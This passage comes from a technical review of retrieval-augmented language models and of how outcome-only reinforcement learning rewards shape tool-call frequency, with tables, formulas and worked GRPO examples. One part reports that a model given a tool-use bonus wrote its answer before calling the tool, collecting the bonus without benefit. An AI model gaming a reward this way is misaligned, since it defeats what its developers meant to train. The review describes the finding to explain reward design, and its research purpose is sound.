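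The ordinary models had little chance to memorize rare facts. Training made eight passes over the text, so a fact mentioned once had only eight exposures, while Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 100 exposures per fact to store one bit per parameter. Lookup requests follow the same pattern for many different facts, so the model gets far more practice at writing requests than at recalling any one rare fact.

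The models with lookups also gave more accurate facts. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, T-REx asks the model to complete short factual statements, and the PopQA questions here concern rarely mentioned subjects. The table gives the scores as percentages:

| Model | FactScore | T-REx | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 382 million parameters, ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 | 22.7 |
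| 382 million parameters, with lookups | 31.9 | 58.1 | 50.8 |
| The same model, database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 | Not reported |
| LLaMA2-7B, from memory | 34.0 | 60.5 | 29.2 |

The small model came close to one with seven billion parameters on the first two tests and did much better on the third, but it could consult a database of 54.6 million facts. The row with the database switched off is better evidence of what its weights stored. Without the database, the model scored 13.5 points lower than the ordinary model on T-REx, so its weights evidently held fewer facts. It still got 38.5% right, so either its weights held some facts or it could guess many answers from common patterns.

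Zhao and colleagues compared their model with RAG and got mixed results. For the RAG baseline, they gave an existing GPT-2 model of the same size, 355 million parameters, four Wikipedia articles along with each question. Their own model scored higher on FactScore (23.9% against 20.1%) and PopQA (52.0% against 37.5%), but lower on T-REx (58.7% against 75.8%). The T-REx questions come word for word from Wikipedia, which makes the right article very easy for a retriever to find.

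Deletion tests gave further evidence that the masked loss keeps facts out of the weights. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues removed the database entries for 5% of the data. By the test's statistical measure, the model then behaved like one that had never learned the deleted facts, and it lost none of its other abilities. Methods that tried to remove the same facts from an ordinary model's weights usually damaged related knowledge or failed to remove the facts.

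#### How many facts to look up

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model should look up every fact. They ranked facts by how much better a model with lookups predicted them than an ordinary model did, which is close to what Toolformer's filter measures. They then trained models to look up different shares of the facts, starting with those where the gap was largest. Perplexity and FactScore kept improving as the share rose to 100%, and scores on general language tests stayed about the same.

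The filter may still be useful despite this result, because the test did not account for the tokens that each lookup adds to training and to every later answer that uses it. Lookups help least with the easiest facts, making the model only slightly more accurate, so under the break-even rule those facts could still be better left in the weights. The test also covered only facts with a simple name, attribute and value. Zhao and colleagues had no comparable way to separate out more abstract knowledge.

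### Later models that search from the start

A lookup that names a subject and an attribute can fail if the database uses different words for them. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the written request with a vector, a list of numbers that the software compares with the entries in a knowledge base. Training teaches the model to copy what it retrieves instead of memorizing it. With 360 million parameters, the model had a lower perplexity than models pretrained on 40 times as much data. On SimpleQA-verified, a test of short factual questions, it scored about as well as GPT-4o mini and better than Claude Sonnet 4.5. As with LLaMA2-7B above, these scores measure the small model together with its knowledge base.

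Both methods build the store of facts as part of pretraining. *KARLA* (2026) is for users who already have a knowledge base and want a model to answer from it.

Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026), in *Search From the Start*, used free-form search queries, which can find whole passages. They trained an annotator to insert queries into ordinary web text, then ran the queries on 134 million web documents. They kept a result only if it shared enough words with the text that came next, a test that takes less computation than Toolformer's comparison of losses. During pretraining, they computed the loss on the original text and the queries, but not on the results. The resulting QueryLM models had 360 million to 3.3 billion parameters.

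Queries and results made up about 36% of the tokens the QueryLMs read in the main web-text runs. To make the comparison fair, Ponkshe and colleagues trained ordinary models with about the same amount of computation, all of it on normal text. A 1.4-billion-parameter QueryLM matched or beat the ordinary 3.3-billion-parameter model on tasks that require knowledge.

In these tests, which came before any fine-tuning, the ordinary models received the same queries and search results as QueryLM, so QueryLM did better because it used the results better. Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned both kinds of model on many examples of searching and let each model write its own queries. QueryLM stayed ahead, especially at the smaller sizes, so this fine-tuning didn't fully make up for pretraining without search.

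The comparison with the earlier lookup models was closer. A QueryLM with 400 million parameters matched Co-LMLM when both searched similar sources. A smaller QueryLM beat Zhao and colleagues' model on six of eight tests but did slightly worse on average. One of the two tests it lost was PopQA, where Ponkshe and colleagues suggest the earlier model had an advantage because its database resembles the source of the questions.

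The researchers started every answer with the marker that opens a query, so none of these scores depended on QueryLM deciding to search. They allowed one search for simple questions and two for questions that combine several facts. Fine-tuning on search made QueryLM more likely than the ordinary models to follow supplied passages that contradicted well-known facts. This helps when a search result corrects an outdated fact, but it also makes the model easier to mislead with false results.

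## How far an external store can replace training data

A developer with a large collection of text can train a model on it, put it in a datastore for the model to search, or do both. Zhao and colleagues' limited-memory models stored some individual facts in their weights and others in a database. For a whole corpus, a developer must decide how much of the text to train on and how much to leave for search.

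Adding text to a datastore usually takes much less computation than training on it. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token and six to train on it. A retriever builds a datastore by reading the text once and turning each passage into a vector. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on a token therefore takes about 120 times as much computation as adding the token to a datastore with a 177-million-parameter retriever.

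### Trillion-token datastores

Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced RETRO in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. The model splits text into chunks of 64 tokens, retrieves passages similar to each chunk, and uses them to predict the next chunk. With 1.75 trillion tokens to search, RETRO predicted the text of the Pile, a large mixed collection of documents, about as well as GPT-3, which had 25 times as many parameters. For models of 150 million to seven billion parameters, retrieval helped about as much as making the model ten times larger.

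Predicting text is a favourable test for a model with a datastore, because documents often repeat each other and the model can copy. When Borgeaud and colleagues removed training documents that closely resembled test documents, they found that the remaining gain came partly from copying and partly from more general knowledge in the retrieved passages.

Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, tested question answering with an open datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens. They put the three best passages in the prompts of ordinary models that had never trained with retrieval. The table gives the scores of Llama-2 7B on two sets of factual questions (TriviaQA and Natural Questions), a test of many school and university subjects (MMLU), and medical exam questions (MedQA):

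| Test | No datastore | 2018 Wikipedia only | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

On the factual questions, the seven-billion-parameter model with a datastore of fewer than 100 billion tokens beat the 13-billion-parameter version without one. On MMLU and MedQA, the smaller model didn't overtake the larger one with a datastore of any size tested. The choice of text also mattered. Natural Questions takes its answers from the 2018 Wikipedia, and adding more than a trillion tokens of other text didn't improve results on it.

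Shao and colleagues found that models with datastores did better than models without them for the same amount of training computation, including the computation used to build the datastore. They left the extra computation needed to answer each question to later work, and didn't compare a datastore of text that a model had trained on with one of new text.

### One corpus, two uses

Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They used the open OLMo-2 design to train models of six sizes, from 30 million to three billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages. They built datastores of different sizes, some from DCLM pages held back from training and some from pages the models had trained on. Each smaller datastore was a subset of the larger ones, so that size was the main difference between them. For every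 question, the software retrieved five passages and put them in the prompt. The nine tests covered common sense, school science and factual questions.

They fitted the results of each test with this formula:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + L_0 - \frac{C}{N^{\delta}}\left(\frac{10N}{D}\right)^{\zeta}\log(1+\eta R)$$

$L$ is the model's perplexity on the right answer, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $R$ the number of tokens in the datastore, all three in billions. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more text. $L_0$ is the level that remains however large the model and its training set become.

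The last term is the improvement from retrieval. $C$ sets its overall size, and $\eta$ controls how early it arrives as the datastore grows. Because the term is logarithmic, the improvement rises quickly at first and then slowly. If $\delta$ is positive, larger models gain less. With $\delta = 0.3$, a model with 100 million parameters would gain twice as much as one with a billion, if both had trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. If $\zeta$ is positive, models gain less when they have trained on more text for their size. On seven of the nine tests, the fitted gains were larger for smaller models and for those trained on less text for their size.

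Singh and colleagues tested the formula on combinations of model and training set that they had left out of the fit, and its average error was 6.3%. The error rose to 11% when they left out a whole model size, mostly because the formula predicted the 30-million-parameter model's results poorly.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a datastore with just one token per model parameter gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed. For a billion-parameter model, expanding the datastore from one billion to 20 billion tokens would therefore add only the last 9%. By contrast, Shao and colleagues saw no obvious levelling off on factual questions, even with far more text. The results may differ because a small sample of the web covers most common topics but few rare facts. A developer whose users ask about rare facts probably shouldn't rely on the 91% figure.

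For the larger models, a datastore of text they had already trained on still gave 72% to 92% as much improvement as a datastore of unseen text. This fits the earlier evidence that a model needs many exposures to store a fact and often fails to recall one it has stored.

### Dividing a corpus

Singh and colleagues also measure the improvement from retrieval in training tokens. They use the fitted curve to find how many more tokens a model would need to train on to reach the same perplexity without retrieval, then divide by the number of tokens in the datastore. On Natural Questions, a stored token was worth 0.23 training tokens when the model had trained on about one token per parameter. It was worth 2.72 at ten tokens per parameter and 13.63 at a hundred.

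Suppose a developer is building a billion-parameter model for such questions and has to decide what to do with the last billion tokens of the corpus. If the ratios hold for a datastore of that size, the options compare like this, in billions of training tokens or their equivalent:

| Size of corpus | Train on everything | Store the last billion instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.23 |
| 11 | 11 | 12.72 |
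| 101 | 101 | 113.63 |

With the smallest corpus, the developer should train on everything. With the other two, the last billion tokens are more useful in the datastore than in training. Averaged over the tests, training on extra tokens and storing them are about equally useful at roughly four to five training tokens per parameter.

A stored token replaces more training tokens in heavily trained models, even though retrieval usually improves those models less, because the benefit of extra training shrinks even faster. The fitted $\beta$ for Natural Questions is 0.35, so after ten times as much training, one more training token lowers perplexity only about 1/22 as much as before.

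The developer can instead train on all 11 billion tokens and also put one billion of them in the datastore. If this keeps 72% to 92% of the improvement, the fitted curve makes it equivalent to training on about 13.1 to 13.8 billion tokens, which is better than holding the text back. This result from Singh and colleagues suggests that a developer who can train on everything has little reason to hold anything back. Their recommendation that developers consider dividing their corpora between training and search makes more sense when there is too much text to train on.

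The exchange rates are much less reliable on some other tests. On CommonsenseQA, a stored token was worth 1,217 training tokens at ten tokens per parameter. More training barely improved the models on this test, so even a small gain from retrieval equals that of a very large amount of training text. On OpenBookQA, the rate was negative at a hundred tokens per parameter because retrieval made the result worse.

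#### Computation left out of the comparison

The comparison counts only tokens and leaves out the resources needed to build, store and search the datastore. Singh and colleagues used a retriever with eight billion parameters, much larger than any of the models they paired it with. By the rule of thumb above, processing a billion tokens with this retriever takes about $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, about as many as training the billion-parameter model on another 2.72 billion tokens. In the 11-billion-token example, the datastore would therefore save no computation unless several models shared it. A 177-million-parameter retriever like the one Shao and colleagues used would need only about 2% as many operations, though it might find worse passages.

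Reading retrieved passages also adds computation to every answer. Five passages of up to 900 tokens can fill most of these models' 4,096-token context. If a model reads 4,000 extra tokens per question, after about two million questions it has used as much extra computation as the additional training would have taken.

### Probability and accuracy give opposite results

The formula above describes how much probability a model gives to the right answer. To get a multiple-choice question right, the model must give that answer more probability than any other option. When Singh and colleagues measured accuracy instead of perplexity, the pattern largely reversed, and larger, more heavily trained models gained more from retrieval.

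A passage from an external store can make the right answer much more probable without making the model choose it. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and a wrong one 0.4%, and a passage on the right topic raises these to 1% and 2%. The right answer is now ten times as probable, but the model still chooses the wrong one. If a larger model starts at 4% and 5%, and the passage raises only the right answer, to 8%, the model switches to the right answer even though its probability has only doubled. A passage can make all the options more probable just by using similar words, and a larger model is probably better at working out which option the passage supports.

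To check this explanation, Singh and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures how well a model divides its probability among the options. As model size or training increased, gains measured by the Brier score and by the error rate rose or fell together on five of six multiple-choice tests. Gains measured by perplexity and by the error rate did so on only one. The reversal therefore appears once the measure accounts for the competing answers.

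This weakens the claim that a datastore can replace model size. Retrieval brings small models closer to large ones in perplexity, but it tends to widen the gap in accuracy on these tests. Shao and colleagues had also found that some models were too weak to benefit. Pythia models stayed near chance on MMLU with a datastore, even at 12 billion parameters, while OLMo models trained on more and better text improved. The claim is better supported for simple factual questions, where the passage often states the answer and the model only has to find it.

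### Retrieval with larger models

The largest models that Singh and colleagues trained are small by current standards. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, used much more computation to train five models, including one with 12.6 billion parameters, and let them search the same collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens that had supplied their training text. They then estimated how much more pretraining each model would have needed to match its MMLU score with retrieval:

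| Pretraining operations | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Pretraining needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| $7.0 \times 10^{22}$ | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| $7.3 \times 10^{23}$ | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

Retrieval improved accuracy at every model size, but the gain fell from about 12 points to under 6 as the models grew. Singh and colleagues found the opposite trend for accuracy. Both findings could be right, because even the smallest model in the table used about three times as much computation as their largest possible training run. Retrieval may help more at first, as models get better at using the passages, and then less as they can answer more questions without them. The two studies used different tests,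 so this is only a guess.

Reusing training text also worked at this scale. When Fang and colleagues limited the datastore to roughly the amount of text a model had trained on, scores on MMLU and a set of math problems stayed close to those with the full datastore. The MMLU gain remained after they removed passages that overlapped with the test questions.

On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, retrieval raised the score of an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.5% to 74.0%, so the datastore supplied nearly all the correct answers about these obscure facts. On MMLU, retrieval was worth more extra pretraining in science and mathematics than in the humanities, perhaps because the passages gave the model material to reason with as well as facts to recall.

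### What the retriever finds

All these results depend on the retriever, which Singh and colleagues kept fixed. Many of the retrieved passages they inspected were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. Retrieval clearly helped with a question about when anyone was last on the moon, where passages about the Apollo missions changed the answer from "200 years ago" to 1972. Adding the right answer to the search query, which a real user couldn't do, modestly improved some scores but didn't change the overall trends.

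The best retriever may also depend on the size of the datastore. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared search methods on collections of company documents ranging up to about 512,000 documents in size. BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the query, performed best once the collection passed about ten million tokens. A study that uses the same retriever at every datastore size may therefore underestimate what a large datastore can add.

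In all the experiments with datastores described here, the software retrieved passages whether or not the model needed them. For the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, Singh and colleagues found that it often returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which rarely helped with the arithmetic. Under the break-even rule, most of those searches would not be worth making, but the models could not skip them.

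## What happens when only the right answer is rewarded

In the datastore experiments, software decided when to search, but reinforcement learning with tools leaves that decision to the model. Zeng and colleagues argue that an outcome-only reward causes tool overuse because it sets the penalty for a call in the break-even rule to zero. Making a call would then be the best choice even if it added 0.0001 to the chance of a right answer, and training should lead the model to make that call every time.

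The argument depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that calls are free, that they rarely do harm, and that training responds even to tiny gains.

### Hidden costs, harmful calls and tiny gains

A tool call can lower the reward even when calls aren't penalized, because it uses up space the model may need for its answer. *PRIOR* (2026), which also rewards only the final answer, limits each attempt to 8,192 response tokens and eight tool calls.

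Tool calls also make answers worse more often than the argument implies. On the easy grade-school problems in Zeng and colleagues' tests, offering a Python interpreter lowered the average accuracy of six open models from 95.8% to 81.3%. The smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, fell from 88.6% to 39.4%. If a call makes a right answer less likely, an outcome-only reward discourages it even without a separate penalty for calling. Four models that had learned to use an interpreter through reinforcement learning lost only 3.3 points. Training may have removed some of their harmful calls, but they were different models, so the comparison is weak.

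A short calculation shows how training responds to small gains. Suppose a model calls a tool in a share $c$ of its attempts at a question. It is right with probability $p_{\text{tool}}$ if it calls and $p_{\text{mem}}$ if it doesn't, so its average reward is

$$J = c\,p_{\text{tool}} + (1-c)\,p_{\text{mem}}$$

Training changes $c$ by adjusting the log-odds of calling, $z = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The push towards calling is the rate at which the average reward rises with $z$:

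$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = c(1-c)\,(p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{mem}})$$

Group-relative training also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the strength of the push but not its direction.

The push toward calling the tool is proportional to how much calling improves reliability, and is strongest when the model calls in half of its attempts. If the model calls in only 1% of them, the push is about 25 times weaker, because a group of attempts seldom includes both one with a call and one without. In a group of eight, there is a 92% chance that none contains a call. A model that rarely tries a useful tool may therefore not learn to use it.

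A gain of 0.0001 is much too small to matter in practice. A model that is right about 90% of the time would need about 36 million attempts, half of them with a call, before the gain was as large as the random variation in the results. Zeng and colleagues' training runs lasted 200 updates, with 16 attempts per question. If each update covered 128 questions, each run included about 410,000 attempts.

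When a tool call doesn't affect whether the answer is right, it appears equally often in right and wrong attempts at the same question, so training on average makes it neither more nor less frequent. An outcome-only reward therefore explains why useless calls persist, but calls become more frequent only if they appear more often in right attempts than in wrong ones.

### Growth on competition mathematics

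Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They first fine-tuned the models on examples of tool use, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers on a large set of problems. A model could make up to 16 calls per problem. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 calls per problem to 6.8 during reinforcement learning. The smallest model's calls increased especially fast.

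To judge whether this was too many, they estimated the most calls a model could reasonably need. Before reinforcement learning, they had each fine-tuned model attempt every problem 1,024 times. They found the largest number of calls in a correct attempt at each problem, then averaged these numbers over the problems. After reinforcement learning, all three models exceeded this estimate. That doesn't prove that the extra calls were useless, because the estimate depends on what the models could solve before reinforcement learning, and the trained models solved many more problems. The estimate also covers only correct attempts, while the 6.8 is presumably an average over all attempts, including those where the model got stuck and kept trying.

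The results on separate tests suggest that difficulty explains much of the growth:

| Model and test | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, grade-school problems | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60.7% | 92.3% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2024 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 10.4% | 40.0% |
| 7 billion, AIME 2025 | 1.5 | 8.6 | 2.9% | 23.3% |
| 32 billion, grade-school problems | 1.0 | 0.5 | 91.4% | 94.1% |
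| 32 billion, AIME 2024 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 23.3% | 56.9% |
| 32 billion, AIME 2025 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 15.0% | 54.7% |

The "before" columns describe the original models, so the changes include the effect of the fine-tuning examples. On the competition problems, calls at least doubled and accuracy rose by 20 to 40 points. On the grade-school problems, the smaller model's calls increased by about half, but the larger model's calls fell by half, so an outcome-only reward does not always lead to overuse.

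Not all of the growth in calls on hard problems was useful, however. When Zeng and colleagues continued training with a small penalty for each call, the seven-billion-parameter model made a third as many calls and lost only about one point of accuracy on average. Some calls probably became more common because they appeared alongside useful ones in successful attempts. Rewarding a correct solution with six calls makes all six more likely, even if only two contributed.

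The paper's introduction also mentions a 65% increase in calls. This figure compares different models on easy grade-school problems, though the wording suggests an increase during training. Four models trained with reinforcement learning averaged 1.42 calls per problem, and six open models without that training averaged 0.86. The difference comes from one of the four, ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls. The other three averaged 0.87, practically the same as the open models.

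### Tasks where calls stayed rare

Three other studies used similar rewards and saw little growth or a decline. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OPENTHINKIMG*, trained a model to answer questions about charts. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on documents, photographs and charts. *Learning to Use Tools* used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table compares them with the competition mathematics above:

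| Task | Tools | Examples before reinforcement learning | Reward | Calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (7 billion) | Python interpreter | Solutions with tool use | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 2.2 to 6.8 |
| Charts | Text recognition, zooming, drawing lines and others | Half with tools, half text only | 1 if right, −1 if wrong | 0.63 to about 0.11 |
| Documents, photographs and charts | Zooming, rotating, flipping, drawing | None | Right answer plus correct format | Stayed near 1 |
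| Countdown | Calculator | Solutions with a calculator check | Full if right, lower if wrong or malformed | Below 1 to about 1 |

None of these rewards added or deducted points for calling a tool, so they are similar enough to compare. The chart study's description is slightly inconsistent. According to one sentence, the reward also depends on the tools' output, but the formula uses only the final answer.

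#### Charts

Su and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 2,942 examples and then trained it for 500 updates. Most of the decline in calls happened in the first 300 updates. Over the whole run, the model's responses grew from about 66 to about 85 tokens, and its accuracy on new charts rose from 45.7% to 59.4%.

They interpret the decline as the model becoming more efficient and learning to call a tool only when it clearly helps. But a reward that doesn't penalise calls doesn't favour a correct answer with fewer calls over one with more. More likely, the model learned to read charts directly and work in text, so calls stopped raising its chance of being right, or even lowered it. The mix of tool and text-only examples made this easier because the model could already use both methods.

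A similar model trained to reason in text, without the visual results of the tools, scored 51.6%, 7.8 points lower. If the better model called tools on at most 12% of the test questions, as it did late in training, those calls would have had to turn wrong answers into right ones on about two-thirds of these questions to explain the gap. Tool use early in training probably helped the better model learn in other ways. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) likewise reports that tools can help a visual model learn even if it rarely uses them by the end of training.

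#### Documents and photographs

Dong and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's habits from before this training matter. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, allowing up to ten tool calls per question. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model made about one call per question, and in the examples they show, it often skipped the tools and guessed from the original image.

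They then added an earlier stage that rewarded skill with the tools. The model was rewarded for zooming in on a region that covered the right part of the image well, and for turning sideways pages upright. The second stage used the same questions, instructions and answer reward as the plain run, but the model now made three to five tool calls per question.

The extra calls helped most where the model needed them to see the problem properly. On rotated and flipped documents, the score rose from 62.6 with the answer reward alone to 77.3 with the earlier stage. On questions about tables, the score was 70.6 with the answer reward alone and 70.2 with the earlier stage. The model with the earlier stage may also have had more training in total, so the calls may not explain the whole gain on documents. Still, training with the answer reward alone left the other model making only about one call, even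 on a task where more calls would apparently have helped.

#### Countdown

In one puzzle from *Learning to Use Tools*, the goal is to make 44 from the numbers 99, 11, 46 and 48. One solution is (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). The calculator can confirm that this equals 44, but it can't find the combination. The developers kept to this limited role in the fine-tuning examples, adding a single calculation to confirm a solution that was already correct or inserting one to correct a mistake in arithmetic.

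Reinforcement learning then raised the average number of calculator calls per attempt from below one to about one. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 35.8% to 56.6% after 100 updates, compared with 50.6% for a model trained without a calculator. The calculator therefore helped, but the model had little reason to call it many times because one check at the end was usually enough.

In a separate run with GRPO, by contrast, reward and tool use both collapsed after about 30 updates. The developers blame noisy updates from groups in which nearly all attempts earned the same reward. Tool calls can therefore fall because training has become unstable, even when the tool is still useful.

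### How training changed the use of a zoom tool

The number of calls doesn't show whether a model has become better at using a tool. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this for a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They trained two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, and rewarded only right answers. Of the two, only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with the tool. At 21 points during training, they tested each model on six sets of questions, with and without access to the tool.

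They then looked at the questions where access to the tool changed the result:

| Change when the tool is available | The model calls it | The model doesn't call it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer becomes right | Call gain | Schema gain |
| Right answer becomes wrong | Call harm | Schema harm |

The schema, the tool's description in the prompt, can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool. Access can therefore help or harm through both calls and the schema, and its total effect is the two gains minus the two harms. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right without the tool. With access, its calls correct nine answers and spoil five, and among the questions where it makes no call, two answers become right and three become wrong. Access then adds 9 + 2 − 5 − 3 = 3 points.

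#### Most of the improvement came without the tool

Even when the models couldn't use the tool, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 63.6% and Qwen3-VL's from 53.0% to 68.1%. By Ma and colleagues' measure, changes in accuracy without the tool made up 70% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. Versions trained without the tool reached almost the same accuracy, 64.4% and 67.8%.

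The harm from having the tool fell steadily in both models. For Qwen2.5-VL, most of the decline was in schema harm, the harm from seeing the tool's description. At first, access to the tool lowered its accuracy from 48.4% to 42.2%. With the description shown but calls blocked, accuracy was 42.6%, so the description alone could account for nearly all of the loss. For Qwen3-VL, most of the decline was in call harm, as tool calls led it to miss fewer questions that it could answer without the tool.

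The gain from calls didn't keep growing. It rose early and then levelled off for Qwen2.5-VL, and declined for Qwen3-VL. To find out why, Ma and colleagues split it into three factors:

$$\text{call gain} = P(\text{fail}) \times P(\text{call} \mid \text{fail}) \times P(\text{right} \mid \text{call, fail})$$

"Fail" means the model gets the question wrong without the tool. As Qwen2.5-VL improved, its share of such questions fell from 51.6% to 36.4%. Even if the model had called the tool as often and as well as before, the call gain would have shrunk by about 30%.

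The remaining questions were also harder, which could hide an improvement in skill. Ma and colleagues therefore tracked the questions each model had failed at the start. Calls on these became much more likely to lead to a right answer. But on the questions the model still couldn't answer without the tool, its success with calls hardly improved.

#### Missed calls

Two of the researchers examined the hardest cases by hand, using questions from three of the tests that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still got 370 of these wrong. It didn't call the tool on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of those and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. In the other 99 cases, it did call the tool. It chose the wrong region in 52 and misread the right one in 37, and in the remaining ten the detail was still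 hard to see after zooming.

So an outcome-only reward can also leave a model underusing tools. This training did not penalize calls, but the model still missed many chances to make them. One likely reason is that a model that often crops the wrong region fails every attempt at many questions, even if a skilled user of the same tool would find the answer, and it learns nothing about calling from those questions.

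#### Paying the model to call

One possible fix is to reward calls directly. Ma and colleagues tried a simple bonus for tool calls, but it mainly changed how often the model called tools, especially for Qwen2.5-VL, and didn't produce a lasting improvement on the hard questions. A bonus can even favour calls that make a right answer less likely. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, or 1.1 if the model used a tool. A call that lowers the chance of a right answer from 99% to 91% still raises the expected reward slightly, from 0.99 to 1.001 (0.91 × 1.1).

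Other experiments had similar results. A bonus in *Diversity Over Frequency* pushed tool use towards 100% of attempts but improved accuracy only slightly. Dong and colleagues found that a model trained with a bonus often wrote its answer before calling the tool. This met the condition for the bonus, but the call came too late to help with the answer. Their earlier stage worked better, probably because it rewarded the model for zooming in on the right place, not just for zooming.

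### When calls rise and when they fall

Calls are most likely to multiply if the tool keeps helping throughout training and a problem has room for several useful calls. The gain at the start matters less if the model can learn to do the tool's job itself. For example, a model that improves at reading charts needs fewer enlarged views, so the gain from requesting them shrinks and can become negative. The gain from searching lasts because training with the retrieved text masked does little to store its facts in the weights. This probably helps explain why the model in Jin and colleagues' experiment searched more as training went on.

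A hard competition problem may take several calculations, and each can raise the chance of a right answer, so training can reinforce long chains of calls. But if a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the calls in those attempts provide no training signal. Tool use should therefore grow most on problems that the model solves some of the time and solves more often with the tool.

The examples a model is trained on before reinforcement learning affect both whether it calls tools and what it uses them for. If a model already calls tools in half of its attempts, reinforcement learning has many attempts with and without calls to compare. If the examples contain only one kind of call, such as a final check, the model may never try a different use that would work better. Dong and colleagues' two-stage experiment is the clearest test of the examples' effect, because it kept the later questions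 and reward the same. Comparisons between the other studies are less certain because their models, tools and tasks all differed.

A cap on calls matters only if the model gets near it. The limits of ten in Countdown and in Dong and colleagues' study were far above the one call the models typically made. In Zeng and colleagues' runs, the limit of 16 left room for calls to triple. Those models also had a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response, so an attempt with 16 calls had only about 500 tokens for each call and the reasoning around it. A tighter token limit could therefore discourage long chains of calls even if the cap on calls stayed the same. None of these studies changed the cap alone, so its effect remains unclear.

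## Charging for calls in the reward

An outcome-only reward ignores the number of tool calls, so a developer who wants fewer of them can subtract a penalty for each one. The penalty can be the same for every call, or it can depend on the question, the model's earlier attempts, or a budget set in advance. Because group-relative training rescales rewards before using them, a penalty that looks small can affect the model's training as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

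### A fixed price per call

Zeng and colleagues used the simplest design. A right answer after $m$ calls earned

$$r = 1 - 0.05\,m$$

and a wrong answer earned −1. Their limit was 16 calls, so even the most wasteful right answer earned 0.2 and still beat a wrong one. As noted earlier, this removed about two-thirds of the seven-billion-parameter model's calls with little loss of accuracy.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question under GRPO, using 0, 2, 2 and 4 tool calls, and all four answers are correct. If each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.9 and their standard deviation is about 0.071, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training therefore makes the attempt with no calls more likely and the attempt with four calls less likely.

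If the developer cuts the price to 0.005, the rewards move ten times closer together, but the standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller and the advantages stay the same. In general, with a price of $\lambda$, the reward is $1 - \lambda m_i$, its mean is $1 - \lambda\bar m$ and its standard deviation is $\lambda$ times that of the call counts. The price therefore cancels:

$$A_i = \frac{-\lambda(m_i - \bar m)}{\lambda\,\operatorname{std}(m)} = -\frac{m_i - \bar m}{\operatorname{std}(m)}$$

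Now add a fifth attempt that gets the answer wrong and earns 0. The gap between right and wrong now dominates the standard deviation, and the price matters again:

| Attempt | All four right, any price | One wrong, price 0.005 | One wrong, price 0.05 | One wrong, price 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, no calls | +1.41 | +0.53 | +0.77 | +1.49 |
| Right, 2 calls (each) | 0 | +0.50 | +0.49 | +0.34 |
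| Right, 4 calls | −1.41 | +0.47 | +0.22 | −0.80 |
| Wrong | (none) | −2.00 | −1.97 | −1.38 |

With a penalty of 0.05 per call, training encourages every right answer and mildly prefers the ones with fewer calls. With a penalty of 0.2, it discourages the right answer that used four calls, although the model may have needed all four to get it right.

Penalizing calls in wrong answers as well would cause a different problem. Suppose three attempts at a hard question all fail, after 0, 2 and 4 calls. Their rewards of 0, −0.1 and −0.2 give advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the model learns to give up without trying the tool. Zeng and colleagues avoided this by applying the penalty only to right answers.

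### How rescaling can punish useful calls

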